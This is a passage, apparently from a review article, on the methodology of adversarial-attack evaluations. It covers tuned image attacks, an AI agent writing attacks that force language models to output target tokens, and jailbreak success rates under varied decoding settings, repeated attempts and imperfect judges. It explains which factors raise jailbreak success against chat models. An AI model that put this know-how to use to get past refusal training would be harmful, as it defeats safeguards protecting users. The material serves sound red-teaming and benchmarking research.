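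Even so, the two experiments support the limited conclusion that leaving PGD at its defaults can be a serious mistake, and that random search would probably correct most of it on most of these models. Guiding the search mattered most on Model 6, which combines several defences, including JPEG compression and random rotation of the input. Settings that get past all of them at once are probably rare and hard to find at random.

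### When most of the options are useless

Yao and colleagues also tested A3 on a search space with many bad options. They added eight attacks that only pick a random point within the perturbation budget and four losses that point the wrong way half the time, which quadrupled the number of attack-loss combinations. Average robust accuracy over eight models rose from 10.0% to 10.3% with the usual 64 trials, and returned to 10.0% with 96.

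The study did not run random search on the larger range, but the earlier formula for the number of draws gives a rough estimate of how it would do. If only a quarter of random draws avoid the useless additions, random search needs about four times as many trials for the same chance of finding a good setting. TPE needed only one and a half times as many. The test was forgiving, though, because A3 builds a sequence of three attacks and does well if any one of them is strong.

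TPE saves trials by testing some attacks less often than others. In one 100-trial search on Model 1, it tested APGD 18 times and NES, a computationally demanding attack that often ran out of time, only seven times. An even split among the eight attacks would have given each 12 or 13 trials.

Bad options become a bigger problem when the search covers the attack's update rule itself, the formula that turns a gradient into the next change to the image. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks*, searched for such formulas for attacks and for training neural networks, and found that most perform badly or never converge. Their method therefore starts with a quick test that feeds each formula random numbers in place of a gradient and rejects those whose output does not point roughly in the gradient's direction. Only formulas that pass count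 toward the 128 full evaluations. A random control for this kind of search should apply the same test, so that the test's benefit is not mistaken for a gain from guided search.

### Random chains of attacks

Mao and colleagues gave guided search a harder task. Their method runs three attacks in a row, each starting from the image the previous one produced. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each position in the chain can hold one of six attacks or nothing. Each attack has eight possible strengths and eight possible numbers of steps. That makes 448 options for each position and about 90 million chains, many of them equivalent.

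They compared four ways of searching for a chain. The table gives the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks.

| Search method | Robust accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 random chains | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| Evolutionary search (NSGA-II) | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

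All three guided searches found stronger chains than random search, but they also had larger budgets. If random search's eight hours were on a single graphics processor (GPU), the evolutionary search ran nine times as long and the other two ran 15 times as long. The evolutionary search also tried about 420 chains, compared with 100 for random search. Random search would probably close part of the 2.9-point gap if it also tried 420 chains, and more of it if it ran for three days.

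The ranking of the guided methods is more informative, because random search's smaller budget does not affect it. Of the three, evolutionary search found the strongest chain and took the least time. Reinforcement learning used five GPU-days but improved on 100 random chains by only 0.65 points, so a guided search with far more computation can still do little better than random search.

Random search also did worse than expected from the study's other results. A single attack from the pool, MultiTargeted, lowered what appears to be the same model's accuracy to 50.12% at full strength with 100 steps, while the best random chain left accuracy two points higher. If random chains draw evenly from the options, each has a 3.3% chance of containing MultiTargeted at full strength with at least 100 steps, so the chance that at least one of 100 chains contains it is about 97%. Such a chain should do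 about as well as MultiTargeted alone, because Mao and colleagues combined the results from every stage, which prevented later attacks from undoing earlier successes.

The scoring rule may explain this result, since it penalises chains with many steps and may have rejected the strongest random ones. The random search may also have drawn its settings differently from the guided searches. Until someone repeats the random search with a stated range and an equal number of trials, the 2.9 points are better read as an upper estimate of what guidance added.

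Mao and colleagues also tested a tuned fixed baseline, a single chain that they found by searching on one model and then applied unchanged to seven defended models. Running a new search for each model lowered robust accuracy by only another 0.1 points on average.

### Stronger fixed baselines leave less to gain

A3's 5.5-point improvement was over the default settings of ordinary library attacks. Its main experiment used a much stronger fixed baseline, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a set order, including two versions of APGD. Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. This time, A3 could choose among all its attacks and losses and alter the defended network to make it easier to attack.

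On five leading models whose defence is adversarial training, the robust accuracies measured with A3 and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.08 points. The attacks A3 found for these models were mostly variations of APGD, which AutoAttack already contains. On ten of the other 19 models, A3 lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack did.

The two largest gains depended on extra computation. Against one defence, A3 gained 1.4 points with its usual time limit of one second per image for each attack, and 47.2 points with a limit of 30 seconds. The longer attack took 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack. Against another defence, the gain was 38.1 points with a sequence of three attacks and 50.8 with eight. Many of the remaining gains came from options that AutoAttack lacks, such as removing a layer that hides the gradient. Random search over the same options might have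 produced these gains too, but Yao and colleagues did not report a random control for this experiment.

#### Three constants that hardly mattered

A good default can leave almost nothing for tuning to improve. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attack called ACG, which takes its step-size rule from APGD. At certain checkpoints, the rule halves the step size if the attack has stopped making progress. Three constants, $p_1$, $q$ and $q_{min}$, set the timing of the checkpoints. The first checkpoint comes a fraction $p_1$ of the way through the attack, and each later gap is shorter than the one before by $q$, but never shorter than $q_{min}$.

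The original constants were 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06, which put the checkpoints of a 100-step attack at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Yamamura and colleagues searched for better values with the tuning package Optuna, running 100 trials on each of five CIFAR-10 models, and chose 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. These values move the first checkpoint to step 43, so the attack keeps its first step size at least until then. The later checkpoints are at steps 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94.

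The first row of the results table lists the original constants, so it can serve as the fixed baseline. Compared with that row, the new constants changed robust accuracy by −0.21 to +0.01 points across the five models and two losses. The average change was −0.1 points, or about ten images out of 10,000. On nine other models, the new constants lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.02 points with one loss and 0.09 with the other.

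The original constants may have been close to the best, or the attack may not be sensitive to them because it halves its step size only when progress stalls. The table lists five sets of constants that Optuna found. Their first checkpoints range from step 26 to step 69, yet no set's result differed from the original's by more than 0.26 points. This suggests low sensitivity, but all five sets had been selected by a search for performing well. Results for random constants, which the study does not report, would show whether poor values weaken the attack.

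### Tuning again for every model

Mura and colleagues tuned the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools a model. They tuned it separately for each of 12 defended models, nine on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They combined three losses with several optimisers and step-size schedules to make 12 versions of the attack. Each version had 32 trials of Bayesian optimisation, for a total of 384 per model. They then tested the best three versions for each CIFAR-10 model, and the best one for each ImageNet model, on 1,000 images not used in tuning.

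On average, the version that ranked first in tuning lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points more than the original FMN did, but by only 0.3 points more than the better of two versions of APGD, which needs no tuning.

Mura and colleagues report that their attack beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models. That count uses whichever of the attack's three versions did best on the test images. The version that ranked first in tuning beat APGD on four models, lost to it on four and tied with it on one. That version also beat APGD on all three ImageNet models.

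The 2.6-point gain over the original FMN cannot be attributed to tuning alone, because the new code also keeps only the sign of each gradient component, where the original rescaled the gradient as a whole. The loss often changed too. On five of the 12 models, one tested version kept the original loss, optimiser and schedule and still beat the original FMN by 2.5 points on average. So most of the gain does not depend on a new loss, but it could come from the tuned numbers or from the new treatment of the gradient. Running the new code with untuned numbers would separate the two.

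The effect of the loss seems to depend on the rest of the attack. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, compared two losses under various optimisers and schedules. Robust accuracy over nine models averaged between 64% and 68% with the logit loss and between 83% and 96% with the cross-entropy loss, so a poor choice of loss made the models look far more robust than they were. In the 2024 study, however, versions of the attack that used cross-entropy ranked among the best three on two of the nine CIFAR-10 models.

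#### The missing controls

The study has no random-search control. Bayesian optimisation added little running time. In a timing test, the whole search took 263 seconds, and its 32 attack runs would have taken about 239 seconds on their own. A random-search control matched for time would therefore need only about 35 trials.

Mura and colleagues also did not try one tuned setting on all the models. They point out that the best setting may differ between models, but they did not measure how much less effective an attack would be if it used the same setting for every model. The difference might be small, because one combination of loss, optimiser and schedule ranked among the best three on all nine CIFAR-10 models, with tuned learning rates between 0.03 and 0.30. A single learning rate from that range may have worked nearly as well on all nine.

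A random control should also score settings on the same images as the guided search. Mura and colleagues divided 4,096 CIFAR-10 images into 32 batches of 128 and ran 32 trials, apparently with one batch for each trial. If so, a setting could score best because its batch was easy. The reported results use separate test images, so an easy batch would not inflate them, but it could still have led the search to a worse setting.

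### Agents that rewrite the attack

The searches described so far choose among options that people listed in advance. *Claudini* (2026) compares this kind of search with a language-model agent that can write new attack code. For this comparison, each attack was meant to make a language model produce ten randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The score is a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce those tokens. Every run had the same computing budget.

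Optuna ran 100 trials on each of 25 published attacks, all against the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its lowest training loss across all 2,500 trials was 1.41. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran about 100 experiments and had beaten that loss by the sixth. Its best version reached 0.12.

Optuna's training loss kept falling during the search, but its loss on separate validation targets stopped improving. Selection bias probably explains part of this. The researchers tested 12 of the tuned attacks on held-out targets, and three did no better than their untuned versions, even on the model used for tuning.

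The table compares the attacks with the lowest average held-out loss in each group. The agent's version ties with another version for the lowest loss in its group.

| Target model | Best untuned attack | Best attack tuned by Optuna | Agent-written attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.05 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.38 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.15 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
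| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 3.23 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The agent-written attack had the lowest loss of the three on four models. On Llama-2-7B, even the untuned attack did better than the agent-written one, although the agent had run 44 of its experiments on that model.

#### Was the contest equal?

Optuna had about 25 times as many trials as the agent, but it tuned on only one model, while the agent worked on three in turn (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B). The fairest test in this respect uses Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which neither had used. The agent-written attack won on both, by a wide margin on Llama-3-8B and a modest one on Gemma-2-2B.

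Optuna could only change the numerical settings of one attack at a time, while the agent could read the code and results of 33 published attacks and combine their parts. When the agent had only one published attack and internet access, its best training loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 2.12, worse than Optuna's 1.41. The comparison therefore shows the value of recombining existing attacks, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent picks numerical settings better than Optuna does.

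The agent also did a lot of ordinary tuning. Its best attack belongs to a family of 46 variants that differ only in their numerical settings. The study has no random-search control, but researchers could easily add one by drawing 46 random settings for the same algorithm and comparing the best with the agent's choice. They could also give Optuna 46 trials. If random settings did as well as the agent's, the whole advantage would come from the new algorithm.

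## Language-model decoding settings retested with equal numbers of attempts

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same label each time it receives the same image. An attacker who tries many settings therefore gains from the extra attempts as well as from any effect of the settings. To separate the two, a control has to repeat one setting the same number of times. Researchers ran such a control on a well-known attack from 2023 and found that most settings made little difference to whether a single attempt succeeded.

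### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$, and the decoding settings determine how the scores lead to a choice. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the model favours high scores:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 they become 52%, 28% and 20%. At zero the model always takes the most likely token. This is called greedy decoding, and it should give the same answer every time.

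The other two settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable ones. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the example at temperature 1, both $k$ = 2 and $p$ = 0.85 would exclude the third token. Raising any of the three settings makes the answers more varied.

### 392 chances against one

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets past this training. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) claimed that varying the decoding settings is often enough to jailbreak a model. They reported a success rate of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text to add to the request.

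The two percentages count different things, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out.

| | Varied decoding settings | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings per request | 49 | 1 |
| Answers per setting | 8 | 1 |
| Answers that could count as a success | 392 | 1 |
| Reported success rate | 89% | 31% |

Huang and colleagues used one trained model to pick the most promising of the 392 answers and a similar model, the judge, to decide whether that answer was a success, so the result for each request is close to best-of-392. By the best-of-$K$ formula given earlier, a request that works in 1 of 100 attempts on average has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison: GCG produces a new version of its added text at each of 500 steps, so one could take 392 of those versions and count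 a success if any of them works.

GCG used more computation, though. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, estimate that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes about as much computation as sampling 92 answers. At that ratio, 500 steps take as much as sampling 46,000 answers, over 100 times the 392 that Huang and colleagues used. The 89% is therefore good evidence that their attack needs little computation, but it does not show whether changing the settings helped.

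### 49 answers at every setting

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 settings, but generated 49 answers to each request at each setting, about 240,000 per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 because the original range stopped at 1.0.

On the 13B model, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, which counts a request as broken if any of its 49 answers succeeds, rose with temperature, $k$ and $p$. These results partly contradict the claim by Huang and colleagues that some settings make a model more vulnerable. On the smaller 7B model, however, single-attempt success rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves probably had some effect.

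Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models, another judge and 100 different requests, which they sent without any alteration.

| Model | Temperature | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

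The two temperatures were equally good for a single attempt. The higher one led by 6 to 10 points after 1,000 attempts, though on Gemma it was slightly behind after ten.

### Why more attempts favour higher temperatures

The rerun also showed that many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled, so the average success probability hardly moved.

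In an invented set of 100 requests, 20 always succeed at a low temperature and 80 never do. At a high temperature, the same 20 succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. With one attempt per request, both temperatures succeed on 20% of the requests on average. With 49 attempts, the low temperature still succeeds on 20%, but the high temperature succeeds on about 94%, because a request with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

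Greedy decoding is the extreme case. All 49 answers should be identical, so the other 48 attempts add nothing. (In practice Chouldechova and colleagues saw small differences even with $k$ = 1, possibly because they had split the model across several processors.)

The best setting therefore depends on the number of attempts. An attacker with one attempt gains little from changing the temperature, while an attacker with 49 does better by raising it. Neither needs to switch between settings, which would help only if different requests needed different settings. The rerun allows a direct test of whether they do, by comparing one answer from each of the 49 settings with 49 answers from a single high-temperature setting.

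### Repeating the request as a control

If extra attempts help this much, studies of other jailbreaks need the same control. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing each about 50 attempts per request but giving their baseline, the unaltered request, one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 published requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 and got a success rate of 83%. The strongest jailbreak had a published rate of 88%, give or take 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%.

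They caution that the 83% and the 88% come from different judges, although they expect the judges to largely agree. It is also somewhat unclear which model they tested, because the main text names the 7B model and the appendix mentions the 13B one for these requests.

The requests make a high success rate easier to reach. Some are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the relevant usage policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% success on Llama 2 7B Chat from a single unaltered attempt. The choice of requests affects the jailbreaks as much as the control, but it leaves less room for a good jailbreak to outperform the control.

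Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test with 50 requests and 100 attempts each at a temperature of 0.8. On Llama 2 7B, repeating the unaltered request beat all eight jailbreaks in their main comparison with each of three judges. This time the control had the advantage because the jailbreaks had only one to 25 answers per request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unaltered request the same number of answers as the attack.

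They also showed that changing the number of attempts can reverse which of two jailbreaks succeeds more often. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that wraps the request in a story succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. When both could use up to five answers, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

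### Equal attempts, unequal computation

Tuning a request can still raise the success rate when the number of attempts is equal. With 50 attempts against Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues reached a success rate of 46% with the unaltered request and 84% with a request tuned by a version of GCG. Even 1,000 unaltered attempts reached only 65%, or 71% at temperature 1.0. An attacker who can send only a limited number of requests would benefit from this tuning.

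The tuning took 250 steps and used as much computation as about 23,000 answers at GCG's usual rate. The control in this comparison never received that much. A shorter version of the attack, with five steps and 50 answers, is a closer match. It reached 64% using the computation of roughly 510 answers, about the same success as 1,000 unaltered attempts. A little tuning may therefore save some computation, but the large gain comes from the version with the much larger budget.

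To test whether optimisation improves an attack's text, Beyer and colleagues also sampled 50 answers at each step and compared them with 50 answers to the attack's first version. Of five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. AutoDAN and BEAST each improved on only one of four models. AutoDAN's handwritten starting text already worked so well on two of the models that the search had little left to improve.

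*MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that, among attacks that spread a request over several messages, one may also beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

#### Different settings or just more tries?

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that studies should report how many requests an attack succeeds on in at least one setting. They tested the PAIR attack on Mistral-7B with three instruction templates. The best template succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They conclude that different templates work on different requests.

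Trying three templates also means making three attempts, but Maple and colleagues did not run the best template three times for comparison. By the best-of-$K$ formula, doing so could have broken between 69% of requests, if the same ones break every time, and 97%, if all are equally vulnerable. The 88% is within that range, so the extra attempts alone may explain it. A defender can still use the figure to estimate how many requests an attacker could break by trying all three templates.

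### How a judge's mistakes can create a lead

With thousands of answers to check, researchers usually let a judge decide which ones succeeded. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another chat model. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate of a single attempt. If the judge recognises a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of failures, the expected reported rate is

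$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models. The judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet it reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it labels 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second. Two equally strong attacks can also have different reported success rates if the judge mislabels one attack's answers more often.

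Repeated attempts compound a judge's false alarms, so an attack with many attempts can appear far stronger than an attack with one, even if neither ever succeeds. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers adds at most one percentage point to the success rate measured with a single attempt. If its errors are independent, after 49 attempts it will report a success for 39% of the requests where the attack never worked, and after 392 attempts for 98% of them.

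Real judges often make more mistakes than that. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. Its designers chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer hazards, and they use it to grade models against a common reference instead of treating its rates as exact. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A dedicated classifier recognised 97% of the harmful answers, while three chat models recognised between 6% and 65%.

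#### What this means for the decoding results

Nguyen and colleagues tried several ways of judging the answers from their test with 100 attempts per request.

| How they judged the answers | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Chat model with detailed scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

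The classifier in this table, which Huang and colleagues built, counted nearly twice as many successes as the human reader did. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier in their rerun, so their best-of-49 rates are probably too high as well. The human figure is also rough, because it rests on one person's subjective criteria.

Success rates measured at the highest temperatures are the most doubtful, because models tend to produce nonsense there. Huang and colleagues found that their classifier flagged some answers made up only of markers for unknown words or the end of the text, and they removed these. Beyer and colleagues, using a different judge, found that best-of-1,000 success on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at a temperature near 1.0 and fell sharply above it as the answers became incoherent. Part of the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained at a temperature of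 2.0 may therefore be false alarms. The rise in success between 0.7 and 1.0 is more reliable, because Beyer and colleagues also found it with their judge.

#### Correcting for false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit of 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the request and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that were harmful.

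This correction is too harsh on attacks with many attempts. If the judge flags five answers to one request, only one has to be harmful for the attack to have succeeded. Beyer and colleagues allowed for this. In their human check, 59% of the flagged greedy answers were harmful, as were 54% of the flagged answers from runs with many samples but only one flag. If errors are independent and 54% of flagged answers are harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of five flagged answers is harmful. Their correction lowered GCG's success rate with 50 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62%.

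That correction may be too mild, because a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request may well misclassify similar answers to it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied considerably between requests. The true rate probably lies between the results of the two corrections. *Claudini* avoided the problem by scoring attacks with a loss instead of a judge.

### When the best of many attempts is the right measure

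An attacker can automate thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed, so the best-of-$K$ rate measures a real risk, and a model that usually refuses may still be unsafe. If the judge assessed the responses correctly, a best-of-392 rate of 89% would be a reason to worry about Llama 2 even if every decoding setting were equally effective for the attacker.

Testing with one attempt can also rank models in the wrong order. Using GCG, Beyer and colleagues broke Gemma 3 1B on 25% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B on 32% with a single attempt. With 50 attempts, the rates rose to 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama, making Gemma the more vulnerable model.

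Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to estimate the risk from many attempts without making them all. They assume that the success probabilities of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of unbroken requests then falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. If $A_n$ is the measured success rate after $n$ attempts, the estimate for a larger number $N$ is

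$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ describes how common very small success probabilities are. The smaller $a$ is, the more requests have almost no chance of success, and the more slowly extra attempts help. For example, if 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But the formula may not suit every model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several leading systems had the necessary spread of small probabilities. Llama 3 8B did not, and the number of requests left unbroken on that model did not follow the power law.

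The number of attempts should also be realistic. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer can retry as often as their resources allow, but a commercial provider may intervene. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful requests had often led to account suspensions.

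## Reruns across datasets and architectures

A tuned attack can beat its controls on one dataset and model and lose to them on another. In the AITL study, random chains of transformations usually did better than the fixed chain on ordinary models but often did worse on defended ones. Benchmarks that rerun many attacks under a common protocol give the best evidence of how often this happens. Their evidence about tuning is partly indirect, though, because they mostly compare different attacks rather than tuned and random settings of the same attack.

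### What the benchmarks cover

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presented TA-Bench, which tests transfer attacks on ImageNet. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) covered both transfer and query attacks, used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and included 14,950 evaluations. *RobustBlack* focused on defended models. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the newest of the four and includes the most attacks. The table describes the four benchmarks' transfer tests on ImageNet.

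| Benchmark | Transfer attacks | Surrogates | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | More than 30 | 10 | 25 ordinary, 3 defended |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 | 5 | 14 ordinary, 3 defended |
| *RobustBlack* | 10 | 3, used one at a time | 1 ordinary, 9 defended |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 | 1 for most tests | 8 ordinary, 5 defended |

The two benchmarks from 2023 predate L2T and OPS, so their winners are out of date. Their controls are still informative because few later studies have repeated them.

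*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a benchmark on medical images, tested 3,500 combinations of four datasets, five perturbation budgets, seven attacks and various pairs of models. It transferred attacks only within a family of architectures, so it cannot show whether an attack made on a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, works on a vision transformer, which compares all parts of the image with one another. In 980 of the combinations, the surrogate and the target were the same model, which makes those attacks white-box. An average over all 3,500 would therefore overstate how well the attacks transfer.

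### What a common protocol leaves unequal

A common protocol gives every attack the same images, models and perturbation budget, and usually the same number of steps. Computation still differs widely because some attacks compute many gradients in each step. In *RobustBlack*, the number of model calls per image ranged from about ten to 4,000, depending on the attack.

Those differences are large enough to determine which attack performs best. VMI-FGSM adds a correction to MI-FGSM called variance tuning, calculated from the gradients at several randomly altered copies of the image. With five copies, it makes 60 model calls in ten steps, while MI-FGSM makes ten. *RobustBlack* also ran the attacks with five times as many steps, which allows a comparison at a similar number of model calls. DI-FGSM in the table resizes and pads the image at random, and Admix blends in other photographs. The budget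 was 16/255, and both targets were ResNet-50 networks.

| Attack | Model calls per image | Success, ordinary target | Success, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 10 | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| MI-FGSM, 50 steps | 50 | 93.8% | 12.7% |
| VMI-FGSM, 10 steps | 60 | 94.8% | 12.7% |
| DI-FGSM, 10 steps | 10 | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| DI-FGSM, 50 steps | 50 | 99.2% | 14.4% |
| Admix, 10 steps | 150 | 98.3% | 14.2% |

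With ten steps each, VMI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by six points on the ordinary model and by about two on the defended one. With nearly equal computation, the lead shrinks to one point on the ordinary model and disappears on the defended one. DI-FGSM does worse than Admix at ten steps each, but with 50 steps it does at least as well on both models while using a third of Admix's computation.

Li and colleagues tested variance tuning more directly, using a version that adds random noise to the image and computes 20 gradients in each step. Their control used the same noise and number of gradients but averaged the gradients without the variance formula, and it was the stronger attack. Two other methods, IR and TAIG, were also weaker than controls that matched their random changes and amount of computation. All three results held under both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_2$ norm. Li and colleagues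 concluded that the published gains probably came from random alterations and averaging. This is the clearest case in the benchmarks of a random control undermining the explanation for an attack's success.

Giving every attack more steps can also favor some attacks over others. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks with momentum, including MI-FGSM, got worse with more steps, whereas MI-FGSM improved in *RobustBlack*. Fitting the surrogate more closely may have done less harm in *RobustBlack* because its surrogate was a wider version of ResNet-50, the architecture of both targets. A benchmark that runs ten steps could therefore rank the same attacks differently from one that runs 100.

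The same default setting can also have a different effect when the budget changes. *RobustBlack* kept a step size of 2/255 when it raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255, so each step went from half the budget to an eighth of it. Yao and colleagues found that relative step size was one of the parameters that mattered when tuning PGD, so part of the difference in results between the two budgets may arise because the step size suits one of them better.

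### Leads that disappear on a stronger baseline

Papers on transfer attacks often add their new method to a simple attack such as I-FGSM. Li and colleagues asked whether the published gains hold when the rest of the attack is already strong. They tried many combinations of random image alterations and momentum rules, using default settings and one altered copy per step. The best combination adds noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the image.

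This combination reduced the targets' accuracy, averaged over ten surrogates, from 91.6% under I-FGSM to 42.4%. On 15 other models not used to choose it, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 52.7%. Random variation at default settings thus produced a gain of 41 to 49 points. On three adversarially trained models, the same combination lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 96.3% to 94.7%.

Several newer methods added little to this strong combination or weakened it. NAA, which disrupts the features in a middle layer of the surrogate, had looked like the best method of its kind. It lowered the targets' average accuracy by 19 points when added to I-FGSM, but only changed it from 42.4% to 42.6% when added to the combination. FIA, a similar method, lowered accuracy by 12 points when added to I-FGSM but raised it by 12 points when added to the combination.

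Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased NAA's gain over the weak baseline, I-FGSM, to 39 points, but NAA still gained nothing over the strong combination. Zheng and colleagues also found that NAA and FIA needed large budgets to do well. The optimality score of Cinà and colleagues does not depend on a single budget.

SGM, which gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, was one method that kept its advantage. With EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate, adding SGM to the strong combination lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 27.8%, and from 55.5% to 39.6% on the 15 unseen models.

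The 2026 benchmark shows how much the choice of baseline still matters. Averaged over 13 models, the attacks I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM had success rates of 31.4% and 32.3%, which is better than plain I-FGSM (27.7%) but worse than MI-FGSM (38.3%), an older attack that needs no extra gradients.

### Settings that suit one surrogate

The best attack can change with the surrogate, even after careful tuning. When Li and colleagues added FIA and NAA to I-FGSM, FIA was stronger with ResNet-50 or VGG-19 as the surrogate, but NAA was stronger with each of the other eight surrogates. Many papers had tested only older networks like ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and would have chosen the weaker attack for the other eight.

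LinBP, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the surrogate, gave even more uneven results. Adding it to the strong combination lowered the targets' accuracy from 33.6% to 18.8% with ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, but raised it from 53.0% to 90.1% with EfficientNetV2-M, so that the attack mostly failed. Li and colleagues had already tuned LinBP's main setting, the layer where the change begins, separately for each surrogate, so none of the layers they tried made the method work with EfficientNetV2-M.

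These layers were chosen on 500 images that were not used for testing. The best layer depended on both the surrogate and the rest of the attack. For FIA with the transformer ViT-B, it was layer 2 with I-FGSM and layer 12 with the strong combination. A user who copied the published layer into a stronger attack could easily start from a poor setting.

Li and colleagues do not report how much less often an attack succeeds when it uses the layer chosen for a different surrogate. The white-box tests by Brendel and colleagues suggest that the drop would depend on the attack, since using the same setting for every model weakened C&W but not their own attack.

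#### New images are not enough

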